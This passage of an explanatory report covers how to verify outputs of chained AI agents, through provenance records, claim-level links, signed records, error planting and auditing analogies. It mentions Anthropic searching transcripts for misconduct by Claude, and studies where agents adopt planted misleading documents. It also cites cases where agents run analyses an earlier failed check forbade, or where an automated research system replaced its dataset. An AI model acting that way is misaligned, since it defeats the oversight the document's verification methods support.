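Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, and no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search largely dealt with the problem of missing inputs, but it still relied on Claude to recognize misconduct by Claude.

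## What provenance records show, and what they leave unproved

Anthropic could search old transcripts for misconduct only because its software had kept them. A *provenance record* organizes such material by linking an output to the inputs, tools and agents that produced it. In the trial example, a reviewer could use it to trace the projected 160 cases back to the trial report, but it wouldn't reveal that the extractor had misread that report.

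### The record for the trial example

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's technical standards body. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or an idea. An *activity* occurs over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organization or a running program. The table applies these terms to the trial example.

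| Activity | Agent | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Extractor | The hospital group's question, the trial report | A note: "4 of 500 (0.8%)" |
| Analysis | Analyst | The note | A projection of 160 cases |
| Writing | Writer | The projection | A report that calls the complication rare |
| Review | Reviewer | The report | An approval |

The full record would add that each agent acted on behalf of the hospital group, and that the note was derived from the trial report, the projection from the note, and the report from the projection. Every entry is true despite the missing zero, because a note based on a misread table is still derived from that table.

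The last row is informative, though, because it doesn't list the trial report. Under the W3C definition, an entity can't affect an activity that hasn't begun to use it. If the record is complete, the hospital group can therefore tell that the reviewer approved the report without comparing it with the trial data. If the row did list the trial report, it would prove only that the reviewer had opened it, and many agents in the failed runs described earlier ignored decisive evidence in their input.

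An activity can also use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the activity used it. PROV doesn't specify when a derivation holds, so whoever creates the record has to decide.

### Three levels of detail

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, compares methods of recording what agents do. Three of the methods differ in how precisely they would locate the extractor's mistake.

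| Kind of record | Entry in the trial example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | The extractor opened the trial report, then saved a note | Which files it opened, and when |
| Link from an output to its inputs | The note derives from the trial report | Where to look if the note seems wrong |
| Link from a claim to a passage | "4 of 500" rests on the line that gives 40 of 500 | Whether the passage supports the claim |

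Only the link to a passage puts the 4 next to the 40.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that even a detailed log can't supply the other two kinds of record. Software can log that a stage read a file, but someone has to remove the file and rerun the stage to find out whether it influenced the output. To find out whether a passage supports a claim, a person or a model has to read both. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers with a limited budget to log each step rather than each token, and to spend the rest on rerunning steps and on clear rules for judging support. This advice is sensible, although one rerun may not be enough to show whether a file influenced the output, because a model's answer can change by chance.

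A link's reliability also depends on how it was created. The survey distinguishes links that the surrounding software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterward, and links that the agent declared itself. It treats declared links, which include the citations in an agent's own report, as the weakest. A model's written reasoning has the same weakness, since the model may cite a passage it didn't use or rely on one it never mentions.

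### Labelling each sentence

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) trains a model to link its answer to supporting tool results as it writes, and then checks the links. The model answers questions about images with seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, it names a tool call, copies the part of the result that supports the sentence, and chooses one of three labels.

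| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Repeats what the tool result states | Text recognition returns "Yamaha", and the sentence says the visible text is "Yamaha" |
| Compression | Shortens a result without adding to it | A long description of a photo becomes "a Yamaha-branded motorcycle" |
| Inference | Combines or calculates from results | The photo identifies the manufacturer, a search gives its first racing date, and the sentence says when that manufacturer entered racing |

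A program checks that every sentence has a link in the right format. A language model then checks that the tool call took place, that the copied text came from its result, and that the label correctly describes how the text supports the sentence.

The researchers first trained the model on examples with links. To build these examples, they removed each cited passage in turn and discarded the link if nothing changed, which is a version of the removal test in the survey. After this and other filters, 14,183 of 23,655 examples remained. They then trained the model further with the reward

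A × T × (1 + 0.5C).

Here A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if every link passes and 0 otherwise, and C is the share of tool calls that valid links cite. A correct answer with valid links to two of its three tool calls scores about 1.33, but it scores 0 if either link is invented.

The table gives the results on 2,550 test questions for four versions of the same model, which has about 8 billion parameters.

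| Version | Correct answers | Answers whose links all passed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, no special training | 26.6% | not applicable | 5,580 |
| Trained to use the tools | 70.9% | not applicable | 4,949 |
| Trained to use tools and write links | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| Trained further with the reward | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

Ordinary training in tool use accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The links and the reward added about 7 points and cut tool calls by 30%. The version trained only in tool use also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on this task, so the 23.8-point lead over Gemini that Yu and colleagues emphasize doesn't show how much the links and the reward helped. A better test removed T from the reward. Accuracy was then 74.6%, which suggests that requiring valid links also helped the model answer correctly. Oddly, the share of answers whose links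 all passed hardly changed, at 91.7%.

An answer could be wrong even if all its links passed. In the final version, the judge accepted every link in 93.6% of answers, but only 78.2% of answers were correct. If both figures cover all the test questions, at least 15.4% of answers were wrong despite passing every link check. A tool may have misread the image, a search may have returned a false statement, or the judge may have accepted a bad link.

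The results aren't broken down by label, but the definitions suggest that inference is the hardest to check. A program can check a quotation by searching the tool result for the copied words. To check a compression, a reader has to compare the sentence with the original and look beyond the copied passage for anything the summary should have kept. Checking an inference can require all of that, plus judging whether the conclusion follows and whether it needs an uncited premise.

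Some inferences are easy to check. For example, a program can redo a multiplication. But the projection in the trial example also assumes that the hospital group's patients resemble those in the trial, and a reviewer who reads only the cited passages may never consider that. In the TRACER dataset, 67% of the links are quotations, 23% are inferences and 11% are compressions, so about a third can't be checked by text search alone.

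A quotation is easy to check only if it links to the original source. Searching the trial report for "4 of 500" would expose the error, but if the writer may quote the extractor's note instead, a search of that note will find the false figure and the error will pass the check.

### Gaps in tests and records

TRACER's benchmark covers a single agent, with no handoffs. Wang and colleagues' survey has 25 entries for benchmarks that test part of an agent's record. Some include labels showing whether a source supports a claim. Others include labels showing which agent caused a failure or whether untrusted material influenced an action. None tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results, through stored memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects and any repairs.

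Such a benchmark would be hard to build. People can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that an agent read but didn't need counts as one of its inputs, so the same run may have several defensible records. Missing entries are hard to count because nobody recorded them. The researchers suggest counting them in controlled runs where separate software logs everything.

The finding applies to the works in the catalogue, not to the whole field. The researchers started from 15 works, followed citations in both directions and ended with 71. No independent second reader checked their coding.

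The survey also considers whether records are tamper-evident, meaning that any change would leave detectable signs. The published descriptions of the systems it reviewed don't establish this. Some systems may have protections that their descriptions omit, but as described, they would let the operator edit, shorten or reorder the log undetected.

If journals required logs from autonomous research systems, as Luo and colleagues recommend, whoever runs such a system could change the logs before submitting them. That may not matter to a developer debugging their own agent, but it matters to an outside auditor.

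### Signed records from software supply chains

Software companies have a partial remedy in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for guarding against tampering. People who install a program usually receive a file built from source code, and an attacker may have altered the code or replaced the file along the way. SLSA's current specification recommends formats for recording how a file was built and for summarizing the checks someone has made on it.

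According to SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments*, a guide from a company that sells code-signing services, SLSA's second build level requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign the record. The third also requires a fresh, isolated environment for each build. The signature lets anyone confirm that the platform issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. In-toto, a related framework, extends this to a series of steps by having whoever carries out each step sign a record of the files that went in and came out.

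If an attacker builds a program from an unofficial copy of the code, the build platform may still sign an accurate record of that build. The recipient therefore has to know what to expect, such as which code repository the package should come from. SLSA's remedy is to compare the record with those expectations.

In the trial example, signed records would let an auditor confirm that the extractor opened the hospital group's copy of the trial report and that nobody altered the note before the analyst received it. But the signature would be equally valid whether the note read "4 of 500" or "40 of 500". The same limit applies to software. SLSA lists code quality among the things it doesn't cover, and SignPath notes that a build record doesn't show whether the source code has vulnerabilities.

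A level also applies to one file, not to the components it was built from, so a program with a high level can contain a component with no level. Similarly, a signature on the writer's report would be evidence about the writing stage but not about the extractor's note. A signature also cannot show that the software recorded every step.

Another difficulty for hospitals is that a complete log may contain patient data. The survey suggests signing only a record's structure, meaning its entries, links and order. An auditor could then detect a deleted or reordered step without seeing patient details. But the auditor could not compare the extractor's note with the trial report, so someone with permission to read both would have to do that.

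### Fixed rules that are wrong

Fixed rules at handoffs have a similar limit. Elina's program, which stopped the inflated insurance payment described earlier, always gives the same verdict for the same handoff, rules and settings, whereas a language model acting as judge may not. But if a rule is wrong, the program will repeat the wrong verdict every time.

The 35 false alarms in its tests show how this happens. None came from a mistake by the agents.

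| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Settings left over from earlier runs made provenance compulsory, and the program overlooked provenance that the agents had supplied | 22 |
| The program treated a correct blank, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing information | 8 |
| It compared a correctly refused insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one | 4 |
| It read numbers of transactions as tax rates | 1 |

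In the largest group, the agents had followed the rule, but the program checked for provenance only at the top level of each message and missed the entries attached to individual fields and items.

The scoring rules were also wrong for three of the six simulated workflows. The original scoring program gave full marks whenever a chain stopped early, so it counted false alarms as prevented errors. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim in September 2026, after reading all 94 stops by hand.

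When a rule raises no alarm, the output may be correct, or the rule may be reading the wrong field or using the wrong reference. In one workflow, the program checked orders from five customers against a single customer's contract, so its contract checks were meaningful for only one of them.

Engineers can reproduce a wrong verdict from fixed rules and trace its cause. Elina corrected the faults and replayed the saved outputs through the new version, although a live test was still pending. It is harder to repair a model that flags a correct report as wrong on one run and approves it on the next.

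### An accurate record of a false source

If the trial report contains a false figure, the hospital group will receive a false conclusion even if every stage works properly. The extractor will have copied the figure exactly, each claim will link to the right passage, and every record will carry a valid signature.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested how deep-research agents handle misleading documents. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and added the documents to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the web. The main tests covered two open-source systems, each with three different language models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

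Adding one misleading document raised the average share of reports that reached the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. Agents were more likely to accept documents that looked like research papers or appeared to come from prestigious institutions. A document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were present from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final report. This is probably because these agents keep searching, unlike the later stages of a strict pipeline, so they may find evidence against an early falsehood.

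Five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had each judged every document misleading in a separate check. This shows that a model can reject a document in a focused check and then rely on it during a long task. It doesn't show how well models detect false documents in general, because the researchers kept only documents that all five rejected.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and 54% when given three, even though it could search the live web. The researchers supplied the misleading documents, so these figures don't estimate how often agents encounter such documents in ordinary use.

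Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open-source systems, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructions to verify evidence lowered the rate to between 37% and 57%. A separate agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Together, the two defences lowered the rate to 15% with one model but left it at 62% with another. The checking agent searched the same material as the original one, so it could find the misleading document again and treat it as confirmation.

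### Weak judgment of sources

Agents may also accept evidence with visible faults. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked the models to estimate it. In some versions, one source supported its figure with impossible statistics.

One source, for example, reported a customer retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval indicates how much a result might vary by chance. For a simple random sample of that size, the standard formula gives

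75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 75% ± 1.7 percentage points.

The reported interval is almost 60 times too narrow. When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the fault in at least 95% of cases. But no model identified a subtler fault in an advertising study more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim they reviewed, so a user couldn't have relied on criticism alone to find the faulty claims.

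When the claim appeared among the four sources, the models rarely used this ability. If one source disagreed with the other three, including impossible statistics in it increased its influence about three-quarters as much as including valid ones did. Models sometimes noticed the fault but still relied on the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, called an interval suspicious in its reasoning, then gave the source significant weight.

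Telling the models to think critically about all the sources made no meaningful difference. The researchers also tried a checklist naming the exact faults to look for, which a real user couldn't write without already knowing about them. They measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the dissenting one.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before and after the checklist | Valid statistics, before and after the checklist |
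|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce blanket skepticism rather than an ability to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. That conclusion seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, which became much less willing to follow the impossible statistics and only slightly less willing to follow the valid ones. It fits Sonnet better, while Qwen became more willing to follow both kinds. Newer models may do better, with or without a checklist.

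### Web pages written by AI

AI-written web pages can mislead a research agent even if nobody meant them to. Suppose the hospital group publishes its report, and another company's AI uses it to write a web article that gives the complication rate as 0.8%. A research agent later finds the article and cites it correctly. The article comes from outside that agent's chain, so it looks like a source, but its figure comes from the first chain's extractor. If ten other sites repeat the figure, the agent may count them as independent confirmation.

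False references have already spread by becoming Google Scholar entries that authors can find and cite. Neither of the two studies of misleading evidence measured how often AI search tools cite AI-written text, so they can't show how common the problem is for web pages in general.

If the article included a PROV record, the agent could follow the derivations back through the hospital group's report and the extractor's note to the trial. Without one, the agent's own record ends at the article, and a reviewer has to find the trial report some other way.

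## How to verify a chained output from end to end

A reviewer has to decide what counts as a source before reading the report, so that they don't stop checking when they reach an article or note that another AI wrote. The procedure below draws on the experiments already described and on older practice in auditing and medicine. Some evidence supports each step, but the full sequence is untested.

1. Collect the original task and the sources.
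2. Split the finished report into separate claims, add its unstated assumptions, and mark the ones the conclusion depends on.
3. Trace each marked claim to a passage in a source.
4. Compare the claim with that passage, not with anyone's summary of it.
5. Recalculate derived values from the source figures.
6. If a source or an early claim fails, reopen everything that depends on it.
7. Report what nobody checked.

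### A verdict on each claim

The task and the sources should come from outside the pipeline. In the trial example, these are the hospital group's request and its own copy of the trial report. A copy from the pipeline's working folder is less trustworthy because an agent may have shortened or replaced it, as one of the automated research systems did with its dataset.

The sentence "4 of 500 patients (0.8%) had a complication, so expect 160 cases" contains four claims: the number of complications, the number of patients, the rate and the projection. Each needs its own verdict, since some can be true while others are false. To find the claims that matter, the reviewer asks whether the conclusion would change if a claim were false. The projection's unstated assumption, that the patients it covers resemble those in the trial, also needs a verdict.

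The checker needs more verdicts than "true" and "false". *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has separate categories for partial support and for insufficient material. It instructs the checking model not to treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and to count a source that backs only part of a claim as partial support. Otherwise a dead link could count against a true claim, and a half-supported claim could pass as a supported one.

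The table applies this to the trial example.

| Claim | Compared with | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group will treat 20,000 patients | The group's request | Supported | None |
| The trial had 500 patients | The trial report | Supported | None |
| Four patients had a complication | The trial report | Contradicted | 40 |
| The rate was 0.8% | 40 ÷ 500 | Contradicted | 8% |
| The group should expect 160 cases | 8% of 20,000 | Contradicted | 1,600 |
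| The complication is rare | The corrected rate | Contradicted | About one patient in twelve |
| The group's patients resemble the trial's | Patient descriptions from both | Insufficient material | State it as an assumption |

The reviewer catches the error at the third claim, which is why the comparison with the source has to come before the recalculation. The analyst stage now has to redo the projection, and the writer stage has to rewrite the passage that calls the complication rare. The earlier approval no longer counts, but the two patient totals do not need to change.

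Going back to the source also shows how uncertain the answer is. With 40 complications among 500 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 5.6% to 10.4%. The group should therefore plan for between 1,100 and 2,100 cases, even if its patients are like those in the trial.

Tracing claims backward can't reveal what the report left out. If a trial enrolled only adults under 50 and the report never mentions age, no claim will lead the reviewer to the age limit. So the reviewer also has to read the source for anything that would change the answer. For a long source, the description of who took part and how the researchers measured the outcome is a good place to start.

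### Reopening what rested on a false figure

Some conclusions connected with a false figure can stay. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a paper about agents' long-term memory, proposes withdrawing a conclusion only when something it strictly depends on has failed and no independent support remains. If the dependence is weaker, the agent flags the conclusion as uncertain. Suppose the finished report also advises the hospital group to keep an emergency room free, citing both the 160 cases and a safety policy that requires the room regardless of the number of cases. The advice can stay because the policy still supports it, but the reason based on the 160 cases has to be removed.

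*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces work on this problem to Doyle's truth-maintenance systems of 1979, which stored the justification for each belief and revised the belief when the justification failed. A spreadsheet similarly updates the cells that depend on a corrected one. A written report has no such links unless somebody records them, so a reviewer without a provenance record has to reconstruct which sentences depended on the 4.

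Giving agents more chances to make repairs doesn't guarantee that the repairs will be good. In the same paper's experiments, a list of unfinished checks let the model GLM complete the same repairs with fewer calls, but some of DeepSeek's extra repair attempts spread an earlier error further.

Models can also state the right rule for a revision and then fail to apply it. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a candidate called S lost its priority, so the highest score should have decided the outcome. S still had the highest score, 837, but two Gemma models dropped it from the comparison and chose X, which had 774. This suggests that a stage should recalculate from the corrected source figure instead of patching its old answer. The example doesn't show how common the mistake is, because the researchers picked it for how many models got it wrong.

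Developers can't count on agents to stop when an early check fails, either. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models industrial data to analyze. Some steps were justified only if an earlier check, such as a test of whether a measuring gauge was reliable, had passed. The researchers varied the data at the same point in the work to compare what agents did after a pass and after a failure. The models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result of the check, then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

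That scoring is strict because it penalizes an agent for running a forbidden calculation even if the final report ignores the result. Experts therefore read a sample of the reports and estimated that they relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks that agents reached (interval 31% to 61%). Explicit permission to stop raised the top-ranked model's score on failed checks from 23% to 79%, but it also made the model stop more often when it should have continued. Twelve of the 13 models stayed below 50%.

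A developer can have ordinary software withhold the next stage's material until the check passes. This works for the trial pipeline, where the analyst stage receives nothing until the extractor hands over its note. It doesn't work when the agent already has all the data it needs for the invalid analysis, as it did in most of the tasks with a failed check.

### What a partial check proves

A reviewer may not be able to trace every claim in a long report. Suppose they pick 60 at random, trace each to its source and find no errors. If 5% of all the claims were false, a random sample of 60 would still contain no false claims 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The sample therefore rules out error rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

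Surgeons use the same arithmetic. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend estimating the upper 95% limit on a complication's probability as about 3/*n* when it hasn't occurred in *n* operations and *n* is above 30.

If the report has 300 claims, a random sample of 60 with no errors is still compatible with 13 false claims in the report. The sample also has an 80% chance of missing any particular claim, including the one the conclusion depends on. The reviewer should therefore check every marked claim and randomly sample the rest.

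Checking the inputs sometimes makes more sense. Suppose the 300 claims rest on 25 figures that the first stage extracted from sources, with 12 claims resting on each. Comparing all 25 figures with the sources takes less work than tracing 60 claims, and it covers everything that entered the chain, though the later stages still need local review. A random sample of 60 claims has about a 6% chance of missing every claim that rests on a particular false figure. If that figure supports only two claims, the chance of missing both rises to 64%.

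All of this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error they see. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, a clean sample of 60 items is consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%, not 5%.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Planting known errors in the work can show how many a reviewer notices. Software engineers did this with bugs in the 1970s, and ecologists similarly estimate animal populations by releasing marked animals and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

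Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, along with 9 real ones. The reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors. If the real ones were equally hard to find, their total was about

9 / (12/20) = 15,

and 6 remain. With only 20 planted errors, this is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which corresponds to anywhere from 11 to 25 real errors.

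The errors have to go in at the first stage. If someone changes 160 to 190 in the finished trial report, a blind reviewer will notice that 0.8% of 20,000 isn't 190. That reviewer might catch all 20 errors of this kind, which would suggest that no real errors remained, and still approve the extractor's mistake. An error planted in the extractor's note before the analyst stage runs will pass through the later calculations and wording, so the finished report will agree with it. A reviewer then has to find it the same way as a real extraction error. (To measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes that began in later stages, someone has to plant errors there too.)

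This requires a test copy of the pipeline, so that no customer receives a planted error. Someone also has to follow each planted error through the chain. About two-fifths of the planted figures in Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline had disappeared by the final report, and a reviewer shouldn't be marked down for missing an error that no longer affects anything.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI reviewer check them against company filings. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company in the same brief, so the same number appeared twice. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, such as transposed digits and figures from an earlier period. A test with mostly duplicated figures would have made the reviewer look better than it was.

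### What auditors and clinical trials learned

Auditors must rely partly on records made by the company they are checking. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The extractor's note in the trial example is information of this kind. The hospital group could compare the note with the trial report, or test the extractor on documents with known answers, though testing the extractor wouldn't show whether this note was right.

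Several other rules in the standard would have helped the reviewer of the trial report. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so ten approvals based on the extractor's note would still be weak evidence. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself, so the reviewer shouldn't settle the matter by asking the extractor whether it is sure. Auditors may choose to test suspicious items, but they can't use the results to estimate an error rate for everything else.

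Auditors who doubt one piece of evidence should also consider how that affects the rest of the audit. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that the extractor dropped a zero has reason to reopen the claims that depended on the false figure and to check the extractor's other extractions, even those unrelated to the complication rate.

A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. For fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025, auditors must understand where the information came from and test whether the company has modified it, or test the relevant controls. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that a modification has made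 the information unreliable.

Auditors don't always follow the rules for testing data and reports. PCAOB (2024) reported deficiencies in this testing in about 17% of the audits it inspected in each of the 2021 and 2022 cycles.

Clinical trials have an even closer equivalent in source data verification, where people compare the entries in a trial's database with the patients' medical records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates that this checking accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

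The I-SPY COVID drug trial gave researchers an unusual chance to measure what that money buys. Its organizers skipped source data verification during the pandemic, but a funder later asked for it. In *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report what monitors found when they went back to the records of 333 patients.

| Measure | Result |
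|---|---|
| Data fields checked | 340,532 |
| Fields changed | 1,234 (0.36%) |
| Patients whose recorded day of recovery changed | 9 |
| Adverse events not recorded anywhere before | 2 |
| Conclusions about a drug that changed | 0 |
| Working time | 61,073 hours |
| Cost | $6.1 million, or about $18 per field |

Each corrected field cost nearly $5,000. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that trials should concentrate on recording data accurately in the first place, which is good advice for AI pipelines too. But I-SPY COVID already did this, using a short daily checklist and, at some hospitals, automatic transfer from the medical records. The low yield from checking its data therefore doesn't show that checking is a waste of money when the first stage was done carelessly.

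The yield depends heavily on the error rate. In a collection of AI-written research reports, discussed below, experts judged 27% of the claims they checked to be unsupported, not counting planted errors. At that rate and $18 per check, finding one unsupported claim would cost about $67. The comparison is loose, because the experts concentrated on important and risky claims, and checking one can take hours.

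The 0.36% also includes only the errors that the monitors noticed. Hamidi and colleagues found no study that had measured the absolute accuracy of source data verification. They point out that trials must keep calibration records for their measuring devices but not for the people who compare records. Planting errors would be one way to measure how accurately those people work.

Partial verification may save some of the time that full verification takes. In *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, hospitals that switched to partial checks needed 9.67 hours of on-site monitoring per patient, compared with 11.99 at hospitals that checked everything. They made almost as many corrections, 21.8 per patient compared with 24.3.

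### Checks at handoffs and at the end

Sakib and Das (2026) note in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* that a final check may not show where a failure began. Checks at each handoff help locate the source and can stop an error early, as Singh and Pawar's gates often did.

Some handoff checks are cheap. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified the handoff errors in 824 logs of multi-agent runs. Distorted results made up 36.8%, missing information made up 29.1%, and most of the rest came from unclear references. Their tool, AgentAsk, reads each message and sometimes sends one of the agents a brief question before work continues. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to the cost. A brief question works well when a unit is missing. But if the extractor has misread a table, the question has to send the extractor back to the table, or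 the extractor may repeat the wrong number.

A source check is usually most useful at the first handoff, when anyone can still look up the figure "4 of 500". After that, programs can check the arithmetic. But only the finished report shows whether the pipeline answered the hospital group's question and whether "rare" fairly describes the result, so the group still needs a final check of the report against the task and the sources.

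### People and models as checkers

People are not necessarily better checkers than AI. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The set included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, most of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 correctly.

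An AI agent then proposed verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept them. In the first round, the agent's verdicts were right about 73% of the time, and the specialists' revised verdicts were right 80% of the time. The specialists adopted 32 correct verdicts that differed from their own and rejected 19 wrong ones, but the agent misled them four times. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

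Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. A checker who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%, so the test shows more about how well people catch errors than about how often they reject sound work. Even so, the combination did better than either the specialists or the first agent alone.

The models cost little to run. One version of the researchers' checking agent matched the final expert labels 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim, or $348 for a report with 300 claims. A version that checked ten related claims together matched the labels 76.3% of the time and cost $0.21 per claim, or $63 for the same report. Building the whole collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of human work.

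A sensible arrangement is to have a model find the relevant passages for every claim, a program redo the calculations, and a person judge the claims the conclusion depends on. That person should open the source as well as read the passage the model quotes, because the model may have picked the wrong table.

How much to check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Lijo told the AI reviewer that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that an error in the finished brief would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. If checking the hospital group's projection takes 20 minutes and a wrong one would waste 1,000 hours of planning, the check saves as much time as it takes even if only one report in 3,000 is wrong.

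That calculation requires a realistic error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained errors, although 30% did, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it was given the true rate. A wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none under the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error. A developer would therefore do better to specify which figures the reviewer must look up than to tell it to be careful.

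Sometimes the check isn't worth its cost. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, and adding a reviewer cost more than twice as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone. By the rule of three, about 67 drafts without an error are enough to show that the error rate is below 4.5%, but someone has to check those drafts in full first, and the result applies only to that kind of work.

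### Where the procedure breaks down

A reviewer can't compare a claim with a missing source. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that, during preparations to seek approval for a cancer drug, monitors spent 594 days visiting hospitals and still couldn't retrieve 12 patients' notes. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) obtained 90% of the records they requested and found that interpreting them took specialist knowledge.

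Web links fail in other ways. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, has a separate category for claims whose links are generic, inaccessible or lead to pages that change. If a conclusion depends on such a claim, the reviewer has to mark the conclusion as unverified too, even if many other claims passed.

Some claims depend on judgment. A patient may not call a one-in-twelve complication rare, while a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation might. Doctors could also disagree about whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital group's. The reviewer can confirm the facts behind such a judgment and name whoever made it, but no passage in the trial report will settle it. Experts may also dispute the source itself. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited paper can support a claim and still be outdated or contradicted by the wider literature.

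In other tasks, checking the work means doing much of it again. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. Even if an AI produced perfect work instantly, an expert who reviewed all of it could work at most 3.7 times as fast. Reviewing a scientific paper may require rerunning its analysis, which AI systems have struggled to do. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents had low accuracy when they compared a paper with the data and code for reproducing it.

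The hospital group can't repeat a 500-patient trial to check whether 40 patients had a complication. It could ask the trial's staff for the medical records of 60 randomly chosen patients and compare them with the trial data. Even if all 60 matched, more than 20 of the other 440 records could still be wrong, which is a large number compared with the 40 complications counted.
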